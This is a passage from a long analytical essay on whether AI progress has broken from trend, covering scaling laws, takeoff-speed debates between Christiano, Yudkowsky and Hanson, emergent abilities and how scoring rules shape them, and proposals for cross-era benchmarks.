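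L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training would remove, because some of what people write next is unpredictable. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.06 and the data term 0.25, so the shortage of data added about four times as much to the loss as the shortage of weights. The same compute could have trained a model of 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens, and the formula gives that model a loss of 1.96, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. These losses are not comparable with the 1.73 above, because the two laws were fitted to results on different text.

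The revised formula has had problems too. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from DeepMind's charts in 2024 and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit put the floor at 1.82. Later work has shown that the constants also depend on the text and the training method. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that models of computer code need more data for their size than models of ordinary language. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied training with plentiful compute but limited text. Repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually raised the loss, but with much stronger protection against overfitting, the loss again fell smoothly with size.

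These revisions complicate the argument for a single trend, because a developer who followed the 2020 law would have trained models of the wrong size for two years. But they are not evidence of a break in 2018. The general finding that loss falls smoothly with scale has held up much better than any particular set of constants.

### An extrapolation made in 2020

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden checked whether GPT-3's benchmark scores, as well as its loss, were in line with those of smaller models. He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and plotted scores against loss for the eight model sizes that Brown and colleagues had trained.

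He concluded that GPT-3 was in line with the smaller models and "doesn't seem to particularly break or accelerate the trend". The average over all the benchmarks turned sharply upward at the end, mostly because ten of them were arithmetic tests, on which scores had suddenly jumped. When he weighted the categories equally, the upturn was much milder. Scores on scrambled-word puzzles also jumped late. He suspected that both kinds of task were narrow and became easy once a model had learned the trick.

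Finnveden extended the curves to larger models and guessed that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more compute. In 2022, after Google released PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, he checked the forecast in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. PaLM beat the forecast on some categories and fell short on others, and its average was almost exactly on trend. He found this slightly disappointing, because two years of better methods should have put it above the trend. In 2023 he added GPT-4, for which only four of his benchmarks had published scores, and the average was again on trend.

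His curves held up well for a forecast based on eight models from one company. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found a similar pattern across 36 model sizes from 11 designs, spanning a 100,000-fold range of compute. Overall performance rose with scale along a fairly smooth S-curve.

Finnveden's result is often a better argument that GPT-4 was unsurprising than that GPT-3 wasn't a break from trend. Every model he plotted was a pretrained transformer, so the curve doesn't show progress before pretraining. His horizontal axis was loss, so forecasting what AI would do in 2020 also required predicting how far developers would reduce loss by then. He noted that sudden increases in spending can cause sudden increases in performance, and that GPT-3 was arguably an example.

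### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered an explanation that could make AlexNet and GPT-3 parts of one event. In March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that general methods that make use of more computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, mainly because computing keeps getting cheaper. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and researchers who rely on search or learning then pull ahead. The lesson was bitter because researchers had often spent years on the approach that lost.

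AlexNet and GPT-3 both fit this description, since each replaced specialised human designs with learning from large amounts of data. Sutton discussed vision but not the GPT models, so treating AlexNet and GPT-3 as one event extends his argument. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* that these systems still relied on human ingenuity. People had designed convolutional networks, for instance, to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the image.

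Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the timing. By Finnveden's figures, the computing a dollar buys had grown tenfold every three or four years over the long run, and more slowly in the preceding decade. That would account for a three- to fivefold increase in computing between GPT-1 and GPT-3, but the actual increase was about 3,800-fold. The rest came from OpenAI's willingness to spend, which no one could have predicted from Sutton's lesson or a scaling law.

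One cause can also produce several breaks. Sutton's examples include chess in 1997 and Go about twenty years later. Someone who fully accepted his lesson in 1997 could have expected computers to beat the best Go players eventually, but could not have used the lesson to predict when. Likewise, someone who accepted it after 2012 could have expected a break in language without knowing when it would come.

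Sutton's lesson may also undermine the claim that AlexNet was the only break. His examples go back to speech recognition in the 1970s, when statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. If GPT-3 was another case of computing overtaking human design, then so was AlexNet, and the trend began decades before either. The best reason to still count AlexNet as a break is that ImageNet errors fell several times faster after it, but GPT-3's lead on the Penn Treebank is also measured evidence of a break.

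## Views that count no breaks, or many

Some writers think sudden advances are rare in AI, and others list four or six breakthroughs. Most of these writers were arguing about how suddenly AI might become dangerous, or how soon a new approach might replace today's models.

### Robin Hanson on many small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that AI will advance through many small improvements. He first debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects advanced AI to arrive abruptly and probably to kill everyone. Scott Alexander recalls in his 2022 essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over many decades.

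In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), Hanson called progress lumpy if it comes in a few large packages instead of many small ones. Research on innovation shows that most of the value usually comes from small advances. Hanson allowed a few exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but he thought AI had followed the usual pattern so far.

Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, because it discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better without it. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, and that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

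Hanson also suggested using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, since larger advances tend to be cited more. If it is, a few papers should have an unusually large share of the field's citations. A paper in Science had found that citations follow nearly the same distribution in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected no unusual concentration in machine learning, but he gave no figures for the field.

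Within days Hanson noticed a weakness in the test: citations may depend on a paper's rank rather than the size of its advance. Suppose the year's best paper cuts errors by 40% in one field and by 4% in another, while the runner-up in each cuts them by 3%. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper twice as often as the runner-up, the two fields will look equally lumpy. Hanson thought this unlikely, but suggested patent data as a more direct check.

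Even good data on lumpiness would only partly settle whether AI has had breaks. Hanson mainly wanted to know whether one team could find a large advance and leave everyone else behind. A whole field can speed up without that happening, for example because many more people join it. Small innovations can also add up to a sudden result. A reader of his post pointed out that many of the improvements behind the first nuclear bomb had no effect on explosive yield by themselves, and that yield then went from zero to 22 kilotons.

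In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (AI Impacts, 2019), Hanson said it was too early to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI, partly because people would know more later. This advice is much safer if AI progress has no sudden jumps.

### The debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (not the economist who wrote about breaks in GNP), also expects mostly gradual progress. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3% or 4% at the time. Yudkowsky instead expected growth to stay roughly normal until AI ended the world.

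Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in writing in the autumn of 2021, and MIRI (2021) began publishing the transcripts that November. In the first transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), they spent much of their time trying to work out what they disagreed about.

Christiano argued that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people work on it and soon find the easy improvements, so a single project has little chance of leaping far ahead. He thought large jumps were more likely in neglected fields, or when a big laboratory takes over a problem from a few hobbyists. He accepted that jumps can also happen in important fields, and put the chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years at about 30%.

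Yudkowsky objected that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower versions of the plane that flew. He also compared AI to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny improvement can turn a reaction that dies away into one that grows. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. If every 1,000 splits cause 999 more on average, the reaction is about 22,000 times weaker after 10,000 rounds, but if they cause 1,001 more, it is about 22,000 times stronger.

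That is a good reason to doubt that smooth technical progress guarantees smooth results, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's models of one were "bonkers" and wanted to bet against them.

**Go.** Their most concrete disagreement about the past was over Go. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, a stone being a traditional unit of playing strength. In the second transcript, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero) was about six years ahead of this trend, after allowing for extra computing. Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen stones with hindsight to make progress look smooth. Christiano replied that the chart dated from 2014, but he also redid the sum in Elo points, a rating based on the results of games. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best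 program of 2012, the old rate was about 200 points a year, and five years had passed:

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead

He lowered his estimate to account for computing and for the inflated ratings of programs that play against themselves, and settled on about ten years. The main advocate of gradual progress therefore accepted a jump at least as large as almost any estimate for AlexNet, and large enough to meet AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. He did not see it as a counterexample, because few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did. A jump in one game is also a poor reason to revise a forecast for AI as a whole.

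Christiano called AlexNet a prototype that had changed people's views enormously and quickly. He thought deep learning had since become more like an industry, with larger but less surprising advances.

Whether AlexNet fits Christiano's rule depends on how its field is defined. A commenter on the third transcript made this objection using the Wright brothers, who had few rivals in heavier-than-air flight but more if the field includes balloons and airships. In 2012, plenty of researchers worked on image recognition, but hardly anyone was training deep networks on large collections of photographs. The rule predicts a jump in the smaller field but not in the larger one, and a forecaster in 2011 would have had trouble knowing which to use.

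In reply to the same commenter, Christiano wrote that a new method that takes over usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster, so anyone who plots both can see the crossover coming. If an old method scores 100 and improves by 5% a year, and a new one scores 25 and improves by 60%, the new one takes the lead after a little over three years. The best score never jumps, but its growth rate rises from 5% to 60%. Christiano would call this gradual, but a lasting change of slope is also a break from trend. Deep networks overtook hand-designed features in much this way, so someone can agree with most of what he wrote and still count AlexNet as a break.

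Christiano thought the transformer's effect was barely visible on a graph of translation quality over time. In his view, it had helped significantly, but much less than making models larger did. He admitted that he had few good graphs to go on.

Yudkowsky answered that a new technology could make little difference to existing tasks while doing far better on tasks few people cared about yet. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, he cited an early method for training deep networks, built from parts called restricted Boltzmann machines. He thought it had probably made little difference to any graph either, but doubted that anyone could have reached modern results without the ideas it belonged to. Christiano doubted that the method had been important.

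Yudkowsky was struck by how many abilities seemed to appear at once in GPT-3, and asked whether any measure captured the change people had noticed. Christiano replied that spending 100 times more is a lot more money, and that the model was "still really dumb". He never said how much progress he would have expected for that money, so his answer doesn't settle whether GPT-3 was ahead of trend.

### The predictions they tried to test

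Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything related to AI, but they had trouble finding a question on which their forecasts differed. Christiano expected OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a huge leap within two years. They also considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year before AI ended the world, but Yudkowsky could not have won that bet until the world had ended.

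The closest thing to a test in the transcripts concerned EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky first presented it as a refutation of Christiano's view, because an earlier DeepMind program, MuZero, had trained on 2,000 times as many frames. But MuZero had reached a higher standard. Gwern estimated that a more efficient version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as much play as EfficientZero to do equally well. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately.

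Yudkowsky agreed that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", meaning that events had fitted Christiano's forecast better than his own. He added that even if progress comes in jumps, someone who predicts smooth progress will be right most of the time. This is fair, because a forecaster who expects one break a decade gives each year a 90% chance of having no break, so one year without a break is very weak evidence against that forecast.

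In a later, clearer test, Christiano put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men had thought this outcome unlikely, and the result favours his view by a factor of only about two.

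### Lists of breakthroughs

Alexander's list is the longest. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he named these landmark discoveries on the way to modern language models:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with at least one layer between its input and its output
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and the large language model
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbots
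- 2024: chain of thought, the method behind reasoning models

Alexander was replying to people who say that human-level AI needs a "new paradigm" and must therefore be far off. He treated the list as a family tree and asked how far back human-level AI and today's language models would share an ancestor. He included each entry because current models descend from it. He also used the dates to estimate how long the next discovery might take, but did not say that progress had sped up at any of those points.

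He recommended forecasting AI by extrapolating from the scaling of current language models. In his view, new paradigms have let scaling continue when an old approach stopped turning extra resources into better results. This is close to Greenblatt's argument that a straight line on a chart is the sum of many advances.

Morris, who ties each breakthrough to a new source of data, wrote in his Freethink essay that breakthroughs on the scale of a paradigm shift are uncommon, but that AI still advances through slow and steady progress.

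In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors and later a co-founder of OpenAI, divided the same years into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. Researchers in the first period tried one idea after another. Then scaling laws and GPT-3 convinced them that they could reliably improve a model by training a larger network with more computing power and data. Sutskever considered this realization the big breakthrough of pretraining because it gave companies a low-risk way to invest.

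Sutskever's dates are close to Greenblatt's, although he put the second turning point at GPT-3 rather than GPT-1. Sutskever's dates mark changes in how researchers worked, which need not coincide with changes in how fast AI improved. He also thought the field was returning to an age of research. He has an interest in that being true, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has less money than its largest rivals and is betting on new ideas.

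Writing in 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth counted two shifts. He recalled thinking in about 2014 that deep learning was another wave of excitement that would fade once people learned its limits. He still thought this had been roughly right until the transformer started a new paradigm before the old one had died out. He excluded diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, because they did not open up whole new classes of applications in the same way. He also noted that transformer models took two or three years to become impressive, so the shift need not have produced a jump in 2017.

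The table compares these standards. The second column covers the last twenty years or so, which is the period Greenblatt considered.

| Author | What the author counts | Standard | How large an advance must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson | No general break; AlphaGo Zero as one large gain | Share of a field's total progress | Large enough to put one team far ahead |
| Christiano | No jump in a crowded field; AlphaGo Zero in a neglected one | Results compared with earlier progress and investment | Much larger than earlier yearly gains |
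| Greenblatt | Deep learning and, perhaps, generative pretraining | Departure from the overall trend | Large enough to spoil forecasts |
| Wentworth | Deep learning and the transformer | New classes of applications | Comparable to the transformer |
| Sutskever, in Patel | Turning points in 2012, 2020 and about 2025 | What most researchers were doing | Large enough to redirect the field |
| Morris, in Freethink | Four breakthroughs | A new source of data | On the scale of a paradigm shift |
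| Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* | Four discoveries, and two older ones | Ancestry of today's models | No minimum effect on the pace of progress |

### How much of the disagreement is about facts

These counts differ mostly because their standards differ. Alexander, Morris and Wentworth all include the transformer. Christiano thought it hardly showed on a graph, and Sutskever's dates put it in the middle of a period. All five could be right, because a method can make little difference at first and still be the basis of what follows.

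Alexander's list is not evidence that progress sped up, because the list would be the same if it hadn't. If a historian proved that the transformer had improved translation by exactly as much as the old trend predicted, Christiano could cite this in his favour, but Alexander would have no reason to change his list, because today's models would still descend from the transformer.

Alexander and Morris both describe large breakthroughs but expect fairly steady progress, so their views on trends are closer to Hanson's than the length of their lists suggests. A forecaster who counted Alexander's four recent entries as four breaks from trend would therefore be misusing them, and would think breaks twice as common as Greenblatt does.

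A break from trend can happen without a landmark idea. GPT-3 was a scaled-up version of a known method, so a list of new ideas could easily leave it out.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone adopted the same standard. Sutskever doubted in 2025 that 100 times more scale would transform AI, while Alexander wrote six months later that language models still seemed able to get better results from more scale. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether heavy investment prevents jumps, which is harder to check. Christiano expected large surprises to become rarer as more people and money entered AI. Yudkowsky replied that many important inventions, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, had come from neglected corners of big fields while most of the money went elsewhere.

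## Whether the measure decides the answer

Yudkowsky asked whether any measure captured the abilities that seemed to appear all at once in GPT-3. GPT-3's loss fell almost exactly on a curve fitted to smaller models, but some of its task scores had risen from near zero to good. Whether pretraining looks like a break may therefore depend on which measure of the same models a forecaster plots.

### Abilities that appear with scale

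*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The score stays at the level of random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs, so nobody could have predicted the climb by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with the scale at which each score rose above random guessing. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and Gopher is DeepMind's.

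| Ability | Model | Weights | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Mathematical word problems, with the reasoning written out | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
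| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The researchers also hand-sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They listed 67 as emergent and 58 as having scores that rose smoothly. On most of the others, either no model beat guessing or scores did not correlate with model size.

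These thresholds can shift. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA scored close to chance, but a version of PaLM with fewer weights (62 billion) did better, perhaps because its training data was better. A flat score is also poor evidence that a method has reached its limit. When GPT-3 failed the WiC test, Brown and colleagues suspected its design was at fault and suggested a model that reads in both directions. PaLM later passed with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

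### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, then:

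whole-answer accuracy = p¹⁰

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 50% to 80% per token is a big improvement, but it raises the score to only 11%. Going from 80% to 99% raises it to 90%. The number of test questions matters too. On a test with 100 questions, the model in the first row would score zero about nine times out of ten, and a researcher would conclude that it couldn't do the task.

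Real mistakes are not independent, but GPT-3 behaved much as the formula predicts. Schaeffer and his co-authors scored GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition by counting how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping suddenly. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict marking.

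A rough estimate using the same reasoning suggests that marking exaggerated GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition but did not create all of it. Whole-answer accuracy rose from under 10% to 80.2% between the two largest versions. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, accuracy per digit rose from under 46% to about 93%. The eightfold rise in whole-answer accuracy is then a doubling per digit, which is still a large gain for 14 times as much compute.

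More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. One required the answer to match exactly, and the other gave full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model ranked the correct option first, and no marks otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability. They took image networks that recognised handwritten digits steadily better as they grew, and changed the rule so that a network had to get several digits right to score at all.

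Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and reported that three tasks still showed jumps under scores that give partial credit for overlapping words. That evidence is a weak defence, because Schaeffer and his co-authors found in simulations that two of those scores, BLEU and ROUGE, drop sharply when the error per token rises slightly. Schaeffer's team did not claim to have explained every case, and wrote that their paper should not be read as denying that language models can have emergent abilities.

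### Jumps that survive better scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues gave stronger evidence that some jumps are real. They trained about 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores on 12 datasets against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of size.

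On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions, and school mathematics problems in each language. On these, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, the researchers also tried less strict scoring, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option, and improvement began at the same loss. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, improved before that point, though the researchers argued that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

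*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained on artificial sequences. Larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to resume a sequence they had seen earlier, but models of all sizes learned it at about the same loss. Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) analyses a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a certain number of layers to solve. A shallower one can't solve it, however its answers are scored.

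Chance also matters, because training starts from random weights and two runs with the same design and data can end differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As model size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common outcome switched suddenly from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers measured a continuous loss instead of exact answers.

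They did not have the compute to train large models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, erased the last layers and retrained each model from 80 random starts. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the training data, the retrained copies of the half-billion-weight model fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above chance. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored at or above chance. This is weaker evidence than the addition results, because much of the split came from whether a model had learned to reply with one of the listed options.

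Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied changes inside models. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the input. All of the larger models learned it, but some of the small ones never did. When a model learned the task, the probability of the correct token jumped between one saved copy and the next. Transferring the attention patterns of 16 heads (separate attention calculations) from the copy just after the jump to the copy just before it gave the earlier copy most of the ability, which shows that something in the model had changed quickly.

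A company usually trains its largest model only once, so a chart with one model at each size can look smooth or abrupt by chance. A record of the best result anywhere is especially likely to jump, because one lucky run can set it.

### Predicting task scores

If loss follows compute and task scores follow loss, a forecaster should be able to calculate the next model's scores from its compute. This has worked better for averages across tasks, such as Finnveden's, than for single tasks.

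Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason by studying five families of models on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 1%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. It predicts the right answer better but now chooses the wrong one. On one science test, the probability of the right answer closely tracked compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the share of questions fell to 40%, and scoring by accuracy reduced it further. The Brier score did not fix the problem, which weakens the 2023 paper's advice to use continuous scores.

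In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, were very noisy or had no trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. Scores on a test of common sense rose cleanly in one study but went up and down in another that used fewer answer options.

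Apple researchers got better results by predicting accuracy directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 runs and fitted this formula separately to each of 12 benchmarks:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and A and α are constants for the benchmark. For models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used in the fit, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on the worst benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier, compute increases 6.7 times in about 15 months. The researchers excluded results within five points of guessing from the fit, so the formula can predict how fast a score will rise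 once it has started rising, but not when the rise will start.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks and reduced the average error from 3.6% to 2.0%. The network learned from each model's earlier accuracy scores and its loss, so it also works best when accuracy has already begun to improve.

Poorly tuned training can also produce irregular results. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no scaling law in small models when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. In their review of earlier work, they concluded that well-chosen measures make task results less irregular, but not regular.

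Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were right that strict scoring produces many sudden jumps, including much of the one in arithmetic. But smaller models' scores often don't predict what a larger model will do, as Wei and colleagues argued, and on some tasks improvement begins only in larger models under any reasonable scoring. Neither finding settles whether GPT-3 broke from trend.

### A threshold in scale is not a break in time

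Nearly all of these studies plotted scores against size, compute or loss, whereas a break from trend is a change over time. A skill can appear abruptly as scale increases, even when scale itself grows steadily.

The thresholds in the table above range from 8.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a factor of about 28,000. If compute had grown steadily by 4.5-fold a year, it would have taken nearly seven years to go from the lowest threshold to the highest, and the abilities would have appeared one after another. Even a single sharp rise looks more gradual when plotted against time. At that rate, the 14-fold increase in compute that raised accuracy on three-digit addition from under 10% to 80% would have taken about 21 months.

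An average over many skills would rise smoothly in this case if the thresholds were spread out. If many skills had the same threshold, as four of Du and colleagues' datasets did, the average would turn upward there even though compute kept growing at its usual pace. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the thresholds are distributed, which nobody knows for skills that no model has yet.

A sudden increase in compute can also produce a break in the trend over time, even when every measure improves smoothly with compute. Had compute grown 4.5-fold a year, the 3,800-fold increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3 would have taken five and a half years instead of two. Language models passed several thresholds in quick succession because OpenAI increased compute so fast, whether or not the thresholds were sharp.

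Only a series covering several years can test for a break of this kind. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of open models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only about 2% of models would beat. They fitted this boundary to the models of one period and checked how many from the next period beat it.

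On four of six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of what the researchers expected, so models with the same compute were reaching about the same scores as before. On hard mathematics problems, later models kept beating the boundary, which suggests that methods or data had improved. The researchers pointed out that a new kind of training recipe would show up in the same way. This is a good test for a break in method, but their data start two years after GPT-3, so running it on data from 2016 to 2021 would be very informative.

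### What each measure implies about pretraining

Loss is the easiest measure to extrapolate, and it was measured in the years before and after GPT-1. GPT-3's loss on the Penn Treebank was about three years ahead of the trend over time but in line with what its compute predicted. But losses are only comparable on the same text, and a model's loss predicts its score on a task only when the training data stay the same. The training data changed between 2012 and 2020. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues observed that loss is also hard to translate into anything a government or an employer cares about.

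Task scores are closer to what people want to know. Pretraining's record on them is mixed. GPT-1's median gain was modest, the pace of improvement on MultiNLI doubled with BERT, and GPT-3 had a lead of about 1.5 to 6 years on LAMBADA, depending on the prompt and the scale. Forecasters who rely on task scores should use several tests with many questions each, and give credit for partly correct answers wherever possible.

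The case for a break looks strongest if the measure is the number of different tasks one system does well enough to be worth using. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-3's record results followed smooth, predictable curves, and that such results still helped move researchers from specialised models to general ones. But "well enough" is a pass mark, so this measure can create jumps, as exact matching does. If forty tasks each improve from just below the mark to just above it, the count goes from zero to forty. There is also no yearly count of usable tasks from which to calculate a trend.

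Economic value is the last measure to change. In 2021, Christiano still expected OpenAI's programming assistant to earn less than $10 million a year at first. By this measure, generative pretraining was not a break from trend between 2018 and 2020. Any later rise in revenue would also reflect prices, products and how quickly customers changed their habits.

| Measure | Was pretraining a break in 2018–2020? | Main weakness |
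| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss over time | Borderline, and only with GPT-3 | Hard to translate into abilities |
| Loss for a given amount of compute | No | The fitted curve starts with the new method |
| Task scores | On some tests | Short records and pass marks |
| Range of usable tasks | Probably | No yearly record |
| Economic value | No | Long delays |

The best evidence for AlexNet as a break from trend, by contrast, is its task scores. Strict marking explains little of its lead, because each photograph had one correct label and its rivals faced the same test. But AlexNet did not immediately widen the range of tasks that a single system could do, since a network still needed labelled examples for each new task. The choice of measure could therefore decide whether AlexNet or pretraining counts as the only break.

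The best measure is the one closest to the event being forecast. Greenblatt mainly asks when AI will automate its own development, so the closest measure is success on realistic programming and research tasks, which is why he relies on time horizon. Loss is a useful check on whether scaling is still working, but it would be a poor choice on its own.

### Data that would settle it

The most useful missing evidence is a set of old and new systems scored on one scale, going back to about 2012. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale for recent models, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is:

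score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise on that benchmark. A model scores 50% when C equals D.

Suppose α is 1 for two tests, and an old model scores 50% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. The hard test is then one unit more difficult than the easy one. If a new model scores 73% on the hard test, it is one unit above that test and two units above the old model. The researchers can compare the two models even if nobody gave the new one the easy test. A chain of overlapping tests could in principle connect models from 2012 to present ones.

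Language systems from before 2018 are hard to add to the chain because most of them did one task and could not take a prompt. Researchers would have to rebuild the best methods of each year and train them on the same twenty or thirty tasks, once with thousands of labelled examples and once with ten. They would also need new test questions that are not on the web, and several training runs for each system, because results vary by chance between runs. This would be laborious but not very expensive, since GPT-1 took only a month to train on eight GPUs.

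If AlexNet was the only break, progress should speed up after 2012 and show no lasting change around 2018 to 2020. If pretraining was a second break, the trend should bend again in those years. If that second bend appeared only when systems were given ten labelled examples, pretraining would have broken the trend in how much labelled data a system needs, but not in how well it performs when labels are plentiful.

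Researchers would also need a stricter test for bends than the one Ho and colleagues tried, which found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. They should choose the tasks and the scoring before seeing the results, because otherwise they could probably find a set of tests that supports either count.

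## How much was new method and how much was more computing

Data of this kind would show when progress sped up, but not why. One reply to Greenblatt's count is that both of his breaks came mainly from hardware, and that future breaks may too. On this view, AlexNet showed that neural networks ran far better on graphics chips than on ordinary processors, and the GPT models showed what a company could do if it had the money to link thousands of chips together. If future breaks do come from hardware, forecasters should watch chip orders and budgets more closely than research papers.

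### The record of training compute

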